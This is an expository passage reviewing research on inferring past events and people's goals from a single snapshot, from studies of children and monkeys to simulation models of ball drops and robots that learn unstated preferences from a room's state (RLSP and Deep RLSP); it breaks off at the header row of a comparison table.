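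Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children reason this way. The children readily worked out what someone had done from indirect evidence. When there was no evidence, they considered how hard any evidence would have been to conceal.

The rule also shows that missing evidence means little when an action rarely leaves any. Suppose there is an even chance that someone lifted a particular cup, that lifting a cup of rice leaves grains on the table 95% of the time, and that lifting a cup of stones leaves a mark 5% of the time. If the cup holds rice, a clean table raises the probability that nobody lifted it from 50% to 95%. If it holds stones, the probability rises only to 51%.

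Younger children have more trouble when they must connect a trace with a particular event. In *What happened?*, Civelek, Völter and Seed (2021) gave preschoolers and capuchin monkeys two cups covered with foil. Behind a barrier, an experimenter broke one cover while hiding a reward and broke the other with a stick. The children and monkeys saw the cups after each event, so they could work out which hole went with the reward. Preschoolers could do this, and so could the monkeys after extra experience. The monkeys and the 3-year-olds did worse when the order of the two events was reversed, whereas 4-year-olds performed above chance. Seeing the cups twice made the task easier than working from a single snapshot, but the results suggest that some ability to connect traces with hidden events is not unique to humans.

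### A student between two food trucks

A person can learn something during a walk, so a snapshot may also show what they have just found out. Chandra and colleagues explored this in one of three additional problems; the other two were a chase in a museum and the cart and pole. They chose scenes where the right inference is relatively straightforward and collected no human judgments for any of the three problems. The results therefore show what the algorithm can infer, but not whether people would make the same inferences.

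In the food-truck problem, a hungry student leaves home, which is on one side of a wall. Trucks can park in two spots, one hidden behind the wall, and may sell Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food. Today a Korean truck is in the near spot and a Lebanese truck is in the hidden one. The observer can see both trucks but does not know which food the student likes or whether the student has looked behind the wall. This is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent acts on beliefs because it cannot see the whole state.

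The picture shows the student beside the wall, walking either south towards the Korean truck or north towards the end of the wall. It therefore includes something close to one observed action, unlike a photograph that shows only a position.

If the student is walking south, the algorithm infers that the student went to look behind the wall and is now coming back. A student who liked Korean food best would have had little reason to go near the end of the wall, and one who preferred Lebanese food to Korean would have stayed at the Lebanese truck after finding it. The detour makes sense for someone who likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least. From a single picture, the algorithm infers with high confidence that Mexican food is the student's favourite and that the student now knows what is behind the wall. This implies that the student was disappointed not to find the Mexican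 truck there.

If the student is walking north, the algorithm favours the explanation that the student has not looked yet and likes Korean food least, because such a student has the most to gain by looking. Suppose the favourite food is worth 3 to the student, the next 2 and the last 1, and the hidden truck is equally likely to be Lebanese or Mexican. If Korean food is the favourite, the student gains nothing by walking to the end of the wall to look. If it comes second, the hidden truck is better by one point half the time, so the average gain is 0.5. If it comes last, the hidden truck is better whatever it sells, and the average gain is 1.5.

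The northbound picture is more ambiguous than the southbound one. The algorithm gives some weight to the possibility that the student already knows about the Lebanese truck and wants it, and some to the possibility that the student wrongly believes a Mexican truck is there. The student would walk the same way in either case, so the picture cannot distinguish between them. A later picture might, if it showed the student turning round at the end of the wall.

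Chandra and colleagues took the problem from earlier work. In that work, an inverse planning model inferred the student's beliefs and preferences from the whole route, and its inferences closely matched people's judgments. That is some reason to expect people to make sense of the snapshots too. But viewers of the whole route could see the student look behind the wall and turn back, which viewers of the snapshot would have to imagine.

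### Thief, guard and exit

In the museum problem, a security camera shows two people in a 7-by-7 room with four doors, only one of which is an exit. One person is a thief trying to reach the exit, and the other is a guard trying to catch the thief. Both know which door is the exit, but the doors look identical to the observer, who has to infer the exit and the roles together. Two ways to assign the roles and four possible exits make eight possibilities.

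Sometimes the algorithm can infer both who the guard is and where the exit is from a single picture. In one scene, the blue figure appears to be chasing the pink one into the bottom-right corner, and the algorithm infers that blue is the guard and that the exit is in that corner. It doesn't rule out that the thief is running past that corner to the one at the bottom left.

In other scenes, the two people stand in symmetrical positions. The algorithm can then infer the exit with near certainty but cannot tell which person is the thief and which is the guard, because swapping their roles would explain the picture equally well.

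In another scene, the thief's identity and the exit are both uncertain, but each depends on the other. A blue guard may be blocking a pink thief from the top-right door, or a pink guard may be blocking a blue thief from the bottom-right door. If those two accounts are equally likely, each person has a 50% chance of being the thief and each door has a 50% chance of being the exit. Treating these probabilities as independent would give four equally likely combinations, but only two are possible. An observer who saw which person wore a uniform would therefore know which door to lock. The corridor photograph in cell 4 had the same structure, since learning which door the visitor had used would have settled the goal.

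### Speed from a still picture

In the cart-and-pole problem, the observer knows the purpose and has to infer the motion, whereas in the food-truck problem the observer could see the student's direction but didn't know the purpose.

For each possible pair of speeds, the algorithm estimates how likely a competent controller would be to arrive at the pictured position with the cart and pole moving at those speeds. Its prior favours speeds near zero, and only strong evidence, such as the picture of the nearly fallen pole, outweighs it. From the picture of the nearly upright pole, the algorithm can't determine whether the cart is moving left or right, because either movement could be a small correction. It could infer much less about the cart from the picture if it didn't assume that something is trying to balance the pole.

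### Is it enough to expect efficient action?

The observer of the cart does not need to attribute any beliefs to the controller, and the same is true in the crumb experiments. Lopez-Brau points out that the crumb model relies only on the expectation that people move efficiently towards their goals, given the walls and doors around them. Developmental psychologists call this expectation the *teleological stance*, and some regard it as a forerunner of *theory of mind*, the ability to explain behaviour by what a person believes and wants.

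Lopez-Brau uses the example of a ransacked house to show what a theory of mind might add to an expectation of efficient action. A valuable object has disappeared from the closet where its owner hid it. Drawers and cabinets stand open all over the house, but nothing else is missing. An observer who expects only efficient action can work out that the thieves went from room to room opening things. With a theory of mind, the observer can also infer that they searched this way because they knew the object was in the house but not where. This gives a detective a lead, since somebody may have told the thieves about the object.

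A model that includes beliefs also explains the scene better. Someone who wanted the object and could take the direct route would have gone straight to the closet, so a model without beliefs has to treat every open drawer as a mistake. If each mistake has a one-in-ten chance, 20 of them together have a probability of one in 10²⁰. If the thieves instead thought the object was equally likely to be in any of 21 places and searched them in random order, they would reach the closet last one time in 21.

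The simpler account could treat opening the drawers as a goal in itself. That would make the open drawers probable, but it would fit thieves who opened them for fun just as well, and it wouldn't explain why the thieves took nothing from them. With enough extra goals, the assumption that agents act efficiently can fit almost any scene, so it explains little about this one.

Experiments with children do not settle the matter. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* describes the hypothesis that most children under about four and a half explain actions by facts about the world rather than by beliefs, which would explain why they fail to predict where a mistaken person will look for a toy. The children in Pelz and colleagues' study were 5.6 years old on average, so most were probably past that stage. The drawer task also required them to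 understand only that someone can lack knowledge, whereas an observer who suspects that the northbound student expects a Mexican truck must imagine someone acting on a false belief.

Lopez-Brau suggests that observers may first reconstruct what someone did by expecting efficient action, then use theory of mind to explain it. This works for the ransacked house, where the open drawers show most of what the thieves did, but less well for the southbound student, whose detour left no trace. An observer who reconstructed the most efficient walk without considering beliefs would see someone heading for the nearest truck and conclude that the student likes Korean food best. To think of the detour, the observer must consider that the student did not know what was behind the wall. Asking people who see that picture which food the student likes best would therefore be a useful test. Those who expect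 only efficient action should say Korean, and those who also reason about beliefs should say Mexican.

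## Whether people simulate the past or recognise it

Rejection sampling and backward tracing give the same probabilities for the corridor photograph, although one simulates walks from the doors and the other builds them back from the visitor. Someone who had memorised the right answer for each of the ten cells would also give those probabilities, without considering any walks. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes (the *computational level*) from how it computes it (the *algorithmic level*). These three methods are identical at the computational level but have little in common at the algorithmic level.

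A model that matches people's judgments may therefore describe the problem they solve without describing how they solve it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner divide the task into detection, reconstruction and explanation, but they intend this as a computational-level description and leave open which algorithm people use. People might simulate possible pasts, see an object's history in its shape about as directly as they see its size, or remember what scenes of this kind usually mean.

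### Which hole did the ball fall through?

Some of the most detailed evidence for simulation comes from a task without an agent. In *Multimodal inference through mental simulation* (2025), Beller, Xu and colleagues used a box with three holes in the top and a triangle, a square and a pentagon inside as obstacles. A ball drops through one hole, bounces off the obstacles and walls, and lands in sand at the bottom. People then infer which hole it came from. Because the ball has no goals, the task tests how people work out what happened without their also having to work out why.

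To model how people imagine a falling ball, the researchers first showed people the hole and had them click ten times where the ball might land. In a box 600 pixels wide, the clicks were on average 62 pixels from the true spot, and people tended to underestimate how far the ball travels after a bounce. The model runs a physics program 100 times for each drop, randomly varying the angle of the drop and the speed after each collision. It closely reproduced the spread of people's clicks, including cases where they thought the ball might pass on either side of an obstacle.

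In the inference task, people either saw where the ball had landed, heard it fall and then saw where it had landed, or heard it fall and saw only the obstacles. Beller and colleagues compared two ways of using the simulator. A *uniform* model simulates the same number of drops from every hole. A *selective* model initially assumes that a ball lands beneath its hole, and simulates one drop at a time. It chooses each next hole based on the probability that a ball dropped from it would land where the ball actually did, plus a bonus if the results for that hole are still uncertain. For example, if the ball lies beneath hole 1, the model first simulates a drop from hole 1. If an obstacle knocks the simulated ball away, the model tries hole 2. It stops once one hole is probable enough.

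The team had published the condition without sound earlier, in *Looking into the past* (2022), where 30 people judged 150 pictures while a camera tracked their eyes. People's choices did not separate the models, which correlated with those choices at 0.91 and 0.92 and with each other at 0.90. The models differed more in how well they predicted response times. With the number of simulated collisions as the measure of effort, the selective model correlated with response times at 0.75 and the uniform model at 0.23. Much of that advantage came from a group of easy pictures that people and the selective model both solved quickly. Without those pictures, the selective model's correlation fell to 0.37, which was still higher than the uniform model's.

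The selective model also predicted eye movements better when people could see the ball. The researchers used the places where simulated balls hit something to predict where people would look. The score is how far the predicted pattern of looking would have to shift to match the real one, so lower is better. The last column shows a comparison model that uses only the positions of the obstacles, the holes, the ball and the centre of the box.

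| What people saw and heard | Correct hole | Selective model's gaze error | Uniform model's gaze error | Layout-only gaze error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, no sound | 72% | 53.1 | 72.5 | 79.3 |
| Sound, then ball | 78% | 54.4 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Sound, ball hidden | 63% | 44.4 | 44.9 | 57.3 |

Someone guessing would pick the correct hole a third of the time. When the ball is hidden, the two simulation models predict gaze equally well, presumably because nothing in the picture makes one hole look more promising than the others at the start.

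Sound could overturn what people inferred from the picture alone. In one trial, 29 of the 30 people who saw only the final position chose hole 2. Of the 30 who had also heard the fall, 21 chose hole 3 and only two chose hole 2. Outa, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Stop, children what's that sound?*, gave the task to children aged three to eight. Even the youngest did not guess randomly, but the ability to combine sight and sound was still developing in late childhood.

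These results are strong evidence that people concentrate on the likely holes, but weaker evidence that they simulate, because both of the main models simulate. The layout-only model cannot distinguish the obstacles that matter from those that don't. Someone who looked at whatever lay between the ball and the nearest hole would also look at the relevant obstacles and ignore the rest, without imagining any bounces. If people looked at bare stretches of wall that only a bouncing ball would have hit, that would be stronger evidence of simulation.

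### Deciding after one imagined past

The selective model often stops after a few simulated collisions, while the uniform model uses a couple of hundred. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that stopping so early can be the best policy for someone with many decisions to make.

Suppose the better of two answers has probability p. An ideal observer always chooses it and is right with probability p. An observer who imagines one possibility, sampled according to its probability, and answers with it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the visitor in cell 4, whose likelier goal has a 71% probability, one imagined past gives the right answer 59% of the time. Taking the majority of three raises this to 63%. Extra samples help most when p is around 0.7, so this is close to the hardest case. If the likelier goal had a 95% probability, a single sample would already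 be right 90.5% of the time.

Samples also take time. If imagining a past took as long as acting on it, and mistakes carried no penalty, guessing would be the best policy. In 100 seconds a guesser could make 100 one-second decisions and get about 50 right, while someone who stopped to imagine one past each time could make only 50 decisions and would get some wrong. Vul and colleagues averaged over all values of p and assumed that the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer. One sample was then best whenever acting took less than ten times as long as sampling. By this standard, the ten samples per goal that Chandra and colleagues used are a lot. The argument applies less to a detective, who has one important decision to make and plenty of time.

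There is some evidence that individuals do decide this way. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum's students predicted quantities such as film takings, their answers were spread about as widely as the model's probabilities, rather than clustered around the best guess. But different people may have had different opinions, which is also a problem for treating the drawn paths in the crumb rooms as samples. Vul and colleagues cite better evidence from studies in which one person answers the same question more than once and the errors in the answers are independent. Those studies tested general knowledge and briefly seen items, not past events.

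Some researchers object that people who use only one or two samples are not doing Bayesian inference in any useful sense. Vul and colleagues reply that these people still approximate it, because they draw each sample from the right distribution. But they assume that people can draw such samples, which is the hard part of inferring a past. At the street junction, an observer using rejection sampling would have to imagine about 91 walks to get one usable past, so even one sample could take a lot of computation.

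### Running events backwards

People could avoid that effort if they could imagine events in reverse. *Looking forwards and backwards* (Smith and Vul, 2014) tested this with 50 students and a ball on a computerised table. The students watched the ball move for three quarters of a second. A vertical line then appeared, and they marked either where the ball would cross it or where on the line it had come from. The hidden part of the path included up to two bounces. Each of the 150 questions about the future had a mirror-image question about the past with the same correct answer.

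The average answers to the paired questions correlated with each other at 0.96, more strongly than either set correlated with the truth (0.87 for the future and 0.85 for the past). People made the same mistakes in both directions, such as placing the ball too close to the middle of the table. This suggests they use much the same process for both. But their answers about the past varied more from person to person.

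Smith and Vul first tried to explain the answers about the past by running their model of people's predictions in reverse. It matched the average answers fairly well (0.92), but people disagreed more than it predicted. Adding uncertainty about the motion the students had seen brought the predicted disagreement closer to the real amount, but biased the model's answers. They then tried a model that proposes starting points and runs each one forwards to test whether it leads to the observed motion. This did worse (0.83) and predicted wide disagreement in many trials where people mostly agreed. Smith and Vul suggest that people may choose starting points more cleverly than this model does, or may combine forward and backward reasoning, much as bidirectional path tracing does.

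For the shorter hidden paths, the median time to answer about the past rose from 2.27 seconds with no bounces to 2.68 seconds with two. The ball would have taken another half a second to travel the longer paths, but the extra distance never added more than about 0.13 seconds to the response time. If people were simulating the ball, they were not replaying its movement at its real speed. They may have jumped from one bounce to the next.

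The students saw the ball moving, which gave them more information than a snapshot would. The task also suits backward reasoning unusually well, because a film of a ball bouncing at constant speed looks just as natural in reverse. A film of a vase smashing does not, and someone who sees the pieces on the floor may have to start from the whole vase and imagine it falling.

### Seeing a bite

People seem to recognise some pasts without having to imagine them. A dented can, for example, looks as if something has struck it. Michael Leyton developed this observation into a theory in which a shape is a record of the processes that formed it. Spröte, Schmidt and Fleming (2016) summarise his rule in *Visual perception of shape altered by inferred causal history*. The observer finds the points where the outline curves most sharply and the local axes of symmetry that lead to them. Each such point is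 a sign that a force acted along its axis, towards the point.

The rule uses only geometry, so it cannot explain why people see that someone bit a cookie but bent a croissant. The two outlines can be almost the same, each with a large hollow on one side. People apparently also use their knowledge of food and details such as the ragged edge of a bite.

Spröte and colleagues tested whether the history people see in a shape changes how they see the rest of it. They drew unfamiliar shapes, removed a ragged "bite" from each, and made a third version in which the edge of the hollow was smooth. People then marked the front and back of each shape. They treated the bitten shapes as complete ones with a piece missing. The marks on the bitten shapes had a correlation of 0.89 with those on the complete shapes but only 0.39 with those on the smooth ones, even though the bitten and smooth versions were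 nearly identical as images, with a correlation of 0.93.

In an earlier experiment, people marked a line along the middle of each shape, and most asked whether they should include the missing part. If they had seen each shape as complete, they would have had less reason to ask. Spröte and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from vision and how much from knowledge.

Chen and Scholl (2016) tried to answer that question by asking observers about motion instead of history. Observers watched a square change into a square with a piece missing, and reported whether the change was sudden or gradual. In some displays the gap looked as if something had been pushed into the square, like a finger into clay. Peng, Ichien and Lu, in *Causal actions enhance perception of continuous body movements*, contrast these with displays where the gap looked as if a piece had been cut out. Observers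 were more likely to see the instantaneous change as gradual when the gap looked like the mark of a push. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner give the everyday example of a whole cookie replaced by a bitten one, where the bite seems to happen gradually. Observers did not need to think about history to judge the motion, so Chen and Scholl conclude that vision itself reconstructs the history.

Gravity can have a similar effect. Wong, Shah and Scholl (2025), in *Seeing from the ground up*, showed people two stacked blocks that appeared either together or one after the other. People reliably noticed the delay when the bottom block came first. When the top block came first, with nothing beneath it, they more often reported that the two had appeared together. The effect disappeared when the same blocks seemed to lie flat on the table. Neither study completely rules out a role for judgment, because observers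 who were unsure might still have chosen the answer that made more sense.

People see only an object's recent past in this way. We see a cookie as bitten, but not as flour and butter that were mixed and baked. We also see what happened to an object, but not who did it or what they wanted. Peng and colleagues did find that purpose can affect perceived motion. People watching short videos judged a catcher's arm movements smooth 85.6% of the time when the catcher faced the ball and 79.5% when the catcher faced away. But these viewers saw the thrower, the ball and the catcher in action. A pile of crumbs has no outline that points back to a door, so the crumb experiments need some other explanation.

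### Messy rooms and stored meanings

People also infer character from rooms. Lopez-Brau and colleagues describe research in which people who saw a picture of a messy desk inferred that its owner was disorganised. From similar pictures, people judge how outgoing, conscientious and open to new experiences someone is. According to one theory, they first infer behaviour from clues such as the number of books, then infer character from that behaviour. Lopez-Brau and colleagues propose that event reconstruction could explain the first step.

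Jara-Ettinger and Schachner doubt that people always simulate the past, because people seem to go straight from a mess to "disorganised" without working out the exact actions behind it. This would make sense, since clothes could have ended up all over a floor in thousands of ways, and nearly all of them suggest the same trait. But a direct association can mislead. An observer who relied only on it would blame the owner of the ransacked house for the mess.

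An association may also come from earlier reasoning. Someone who sees a coat on an empty chair for the first time may work out that a person put it there to keep the seat. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner suggest that people can store this conclusion and then immediately recognise the next coat on a chair as a sign that the seat is taken. An adult's quick recognition therefore doesn't show that the adult never had to work out what the coat meant.

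Associations can also run backwards in time. *Forward and backward prediction in learning and perception* points to research on learning from sequences, in which people learn how probable earlier events are given the present one, as well as what is likely to follow. A parent who has often found crumbs after the younger child's snack could then think of that child at once on seeing crumbs. But the association is based on past frequencies, so the crumbs may still bring the younger child to mind in a week when only the older one is at home.

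Even for falling and bouncing objects, researchers disagree about how much people simulate. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people seem to use a learned shortcut from what they see to an answer. Such shortcuts are quick and usually good enough, but they don't adapt well to new situations. That may be why distances alone predicted people's judgments poorly in the crumb rooms, where the layout kept changing.

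### Tracks without an animal

The vervet monkeys that ignore python tracks have seen the snakes and the tracks together, so that experience is not enough for them to read the tracks. In Jara-Ettinger and Schachner's account of the human ability, people use actions to link their knowledge of how objects behave to their knowledge of how agents behave. This suggests one explanation for the vervets' failure, which is that they might know a good deal about snakes and something about sand without being able to connect the two.

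But understanding a python's track takes very little social knowledge. An observer only has to know that a heavy body moving over sand leaves a groove, not what the snake wanted. The monkeys' difficulty might therefore be with marks in general. Researchers could test this by rolling a fruit through sand and out of sight, then seeing whether a monkey that had not watched it roll would follow the groove. A monkey that followed the groove to the fruit but ignored python tracks would have a problem specific to agents. One that ignored both might not understand how marks form, or might not pay attention to the ground.

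Animals can also use traces without any such understanding. Ants follow chemical trails and many predators follow scent. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that these abilities may be narrow and specialised. People do not always need to combine the two kinds of knowledge either. The ball in the box involves physics but no agent, and a messy room can suggest a trait even if the observer doesn't work out how each object got there. Combining them matters most for an unfamiliar trace, such as a pile of crumbs in a room the observer has never seen.

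### Telling the accounts apart

A sudden change to a familiar scene would show whether people rely on memory or simulation. Suppose people have watched many visitors in the corridor and learned that someone in cell 4 usually wants goal 2. The caretaker then tells them that the door at cell 5 has been bricked up, so any visitor in cell 4 must now have come from cell 0 and be heading for goal 9. People who imagine the possible walks should change their answer immediately, while people who rely on what they have learned should keep choosing goal 2 until they have seen enough new visitors.

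Researchers could test whether the effect is perceptual by telling people that a cookie came out of a mould with a bite-shaped notch, then repeating Chen and Scholl's experiment with a picture of it. If the notch still seems to open gradually, vision is supplying a history the observer knows is untrue. If the effect disappears, belief influences it more than the original result suggests.

Response times could help too, but only if the researchers kept the difficulty of the choice constant, because people answer slowly when two explanations are almost equally probable, whatever method they use to compare them. The researchers could do this by comparing rooms where the crumbs give the same probabilities but the routes have different numbers of turns. If people imagine a route turn by turn, they should take longer over routes with more turns, as Smith and Vul's students did over paths with more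 bounces.

Eye tracking would be the most direct test of whether people simulate the past in the crumb rooms. Someone retracing the agent's steps should look along the route from a door to the crumbs, including where it bends around a wall. The squares along the way are often empty, so someone who compares distances or recalls a similar room has little reason to look at them.

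## Learning what people want from the state of a room

A household robot could use this inference to avoid mistakes. Suppose Alice tells her robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. A robot that follows the instruction literally may knock the vase over. But people often cross this room and the vase is intact, so they have presumably been walking around it. By the time a robot arrives, people have been acting in a room for so long that its state already reflects many of their preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), turned this observation into a method. (This is not the Shah who studied block structures.)

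Most of Alice's unstated preferences are about what should not change. She wants the robot at the door, but she also wants the vase unbroken, the window shut and the cat alive, and she could never list everything. AI researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*.

### From demonstrations to one state

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means recovering a reward function from someone's behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with copying an expert's actions, such as turning right at a particular intersection. A robot that knows why the expert turned right can also choose sensibly at an intersection where it has never seen anyone drive. Inverse reinforcement learning resembles inverse planning, but the answer is usually a set of numerical weights instead of one goal from a list.

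The weights are hard to determine because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If Alice always walks around the vase, a penalty of 50 for breaking it explains her route about as well as a penalty of 5. For this reason, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes rewards as typically only partially identified.

Most methods learn from demonstrations, which are whole paths with their actions. Shah and colleagues use only the last state of a path that nobody recorded. They write the reward of a state s as θ · f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and θ gives each feature a weight. The likelihood of the observed state s₀ is

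p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The sum covers every past of exactly T steps that ends in s₀. For each past, p(s₋T) is the probability of its start state, π is the policy of a noisily rational agent with weights θ, and P is the probability that an action leads to the next state. The method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

RLSP starts with a guess at the weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes s₀ more probable. To find that direction, it needs the gradient of ln p(s₀ | θ), which is the gradient of p(s₀ | θ) divided by p(s₀ | θ) itself. Since p(s₀ | θ) is a sum over pasts, its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and the gradient of each p(past | θ) equals p(past | θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ). Dividing by p(s₀ | θ) turns the first factor into the probability of that past given the observed state:

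∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ)

The last factor is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched that past. When each action has only one possible outcome, this gradient equals the feature totals along the past minus the totals expected from an agent that has the current weights and starts in the same place. RLSP therefore treats each possible past as a demonstration and averages the resulting gradients, giving more weight to more probable pasts.

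Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, by one of two equally short routes, and one route goes through the vase. RLSP begins with a weight of zero on broken vases. In every past that fits the intact vase, she broke none, but an indifferent Alice would break half a vase on average. The gradient is 0 − 0.5, so the weight goes down. A stronger dislike of breakages always makes an intact vase more probable, so the weight would keep falling without limit. To prevent this, Shah and colleagues add a Gaussian prior that favours weights near zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at −0.40, and an Alice with that weight would break the vase on 40% of crossings. If the vase has survived ten crossings, with a separate choice of route each time, the weight settles at −1.63, and she would break it on 16% of crossings. An intact vase on a busy route is stronger evidence that Alice avoids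 breaking it, because an indifferent Alice would leave it intact after ten crossings only once in 1,024 times.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five grid worlds. In each, they gave the robot a specified reward that left out something Alice cared about. The robot maximised the inferred reward plus the specified reward weighted by λ. It needed both because with the inferred reward alone it would usually stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice's efforts led to s₀, so s₀ tends to have the highest inferred reward.

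They compared RLSP with three simpler policies. One follows only the specified reward. Another also penalises any change in the features of the room. The third, called *relative reachability*, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. In the first round of tests, RLSP also knew the state of the room T steps earlier, so it had two states to work from rather than one.

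| World | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
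| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The policy that penalises change breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP infers that Alice dislikes broken trains, but it puts no weight on the train's position, since no preference about position helps to explain the state of the room.

In the apple world, the robot has no instructions. The basket was empty at the start and now holds two apples, so RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, and the robot continues picking them. Neither penalty can lead to this behaviour, because a penalty can only discourage the robot from acting.

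The battery world tests whether a robot can recognise a change that Alice would welcome. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. The room had two spare batteries at the start and has one now. Both penalties count using up the last battery as damage. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train running, but also that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would have left the room in almost the same state. The mistake does no harm here, but a robot that applied it in another room might throw the batteries away.

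These results show that the idea can work but give little evidence of how often it would. The researchers designed the worlds to display the method's properties, wrote the features by hand and gave the robot exact knowledge of how the world behaves. They also tuned λ for every method against Alice's true reward, which a robot in a real home would not know.

### Why ignorance saved the far-away vase

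With RLSP, the robot breaks the far-away vase on its route because RLSP gives that vase a weight near zero. Alice started in the bottom left corner, and no sensible path from there to her goal goes past the vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it.

Shah and colleagues then ran the tests again without giving RLSP Alice's starting state, treating every state as equally likely. This time the robot walked around the far-away vase. Alice might have started at the purple door, and the shortest path from there to her goal runs through the vase. If she did, she must have taken a longer route to avoid breaking it, so the intact vase is evidence that she cares about it.

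The researchers explain that a wider range of pasts keeps RLSP from *overfitting*, or inferring too much from the few pasts that fit a known start. The results from the first room support this explanation. From a known start, RLSP inferred a slight liking for carpets merely because most routes to Alice's door crossed one, and this inferred liking nearly vanished when the start was unknown.

For the far-away vase, though, the improvement is partly luck. If a cardboard box that Alice would happily trample had stood in the same place, it would have survived for the same reason, and RLSP would have inferred that she wanted to keep it. Knowing less about the starting state made the robot careful about objects that Alice had never had a chance to damage, but it didn't give the robot better evidence about vases. Such caution is a good policy when a detour is easy and a breakage cannot be undone.

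Not knowing the starting state also weakened some correct inferences. The basket might already have held an apple or two, in which case Alice had picked fewer and presumably wanted them less. But the robot still harvested apples and put the battery in the train.

### How long has Alice lived here?

The user has to choose T, the number of steps Alice is assumed to have taken. If T is too small, RLSP learns little, because someone who has taken only one or two steps could be on the way to almost anything, and an intact vase isn't evidence that Alice avoided it if she hasn't had time to reach it.

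The effect of setting T too large depends on the kind of preference. RLSP still infers correctly that Alice dislikes broken vases, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. But picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she hardly wants apples, since she could have picked far more. In the battery world, a past of 100 steps fits only if Alice waited until the 98th to replace the battery, and no simple preference explains that wait.

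Shah and colleagues conclude that performance degrades gracefully, because a robot given the wrong T still does about as well as one that only follows the instruction. Chandra and colleagues call the method highly sensitive to T. Both descriptions fit the results, because a T that is too long undermines the robot's inferences about tasks but not its inferences about what to leave alone.

No single value of T fits everything in a real room. The sofa may have been in place for ten years and the coffee cup for ten minutes. A robot that assumed ten years for both would wrongly infer that Alice strongly wants a cup kept on the arm of the sofa.

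### Learning to simulate backwards

RLSP calculates its sum exactly by working through every state, so it cannot handle a world with continuous positions and speeds. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which replaces the exact sum with samples from neural networks.

Deep RLSP trains two networks on simulated runs, where the answers are known. One learns which action the agent probably took just before reaching a given state, and the other learns what the state was before that action. Applying them in turn reconstructs the agent's past step by step, backwards from s₀. Backward path tracing does something similar, but it corrects each choice with a weight, whereas Deep RLSP relies on the networks being right.

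For each update of the reward weights, the algorithm first simulates backwards from s₀ and adds up the features along the way. It then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using an agent with the current weights, and adds up the features again. Finally, it moves the weights by the difference between the two totals. If the current guess is that Alice likes smashing vases, the forward agent smashes the vase. The backward runs contain no breakages because the vase is intact in s₀, so the update lowers the reward for breaking it.

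Another network learns the features by encoding each state as 30 numbers and reconstructing the state from them. The researchers did not use a network to learn the whole reward function, because one state contains so little information that the network could learn to reward only s₀.

Small errors in the backward networks build up with every step, so Deep RLSP starts with pasts of one step and lengthens them to ten. Pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results. The method also drops the prior on start states. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this loss with a traveller leaving San Francisco airport. We would guess her flight differently if we knew she had started in Tokyo rather than New York.

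They tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots, including a pole to balance, a two-legged running figure called the half-cheetah, and a one-legged hopper. They trained an expert on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP a few states from its runs. These states include positions and also speeds, which a photograph would not show. The table gives average scores from a single state. *GAIL*, a standard imitation learning method, also saw the expert's action and the next state. *AverageFeatures* ignores the past and rewards the robot for being in states like the one observed.

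| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, falls cost points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP beats GAIL, an imitation learning method, at running. It also beats GAIL on the hopper when a fall doesn't end the episode. GAIL's hopper mostly stood still or toppled slowly, which scores well if falling early is the main danger. But AverageFeatures beats Deep RLSP on four of the five tasks without simulating any past. A half-cheetah at full speed is already doing what the expert wants, so a robot can learn the task by trying to stay in that state. The pole result is less reliable than it looks, because each figure averages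 three runs and the reported error of 299 implies that one run scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing.

Simulating the past helped more when the observed state did not already resemble the goal. Lindner and colleagues also ran the vase, train, apple and battery worlds with the hand-written features, and Deep RLSP matched the original method in all of them. But AverageFeatures, given a room with one battery left, inferred that the robot should save the battery.

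Given one state of a half-cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. AverageFeatures learned nothing similar. Jumping was harder because a figure in mid-air could be doing many kinds of jump, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match the original jump reasonably closely. The researchers judged these skills by watching videos because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive.

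### How these methods differ from the snapshot model

RLSP and the snapshot model of Chandra and colleagues use the same sum over possible pasts, but they make different assumptions about time.

| | RLSP | Deep RLSP | Snapshot model |
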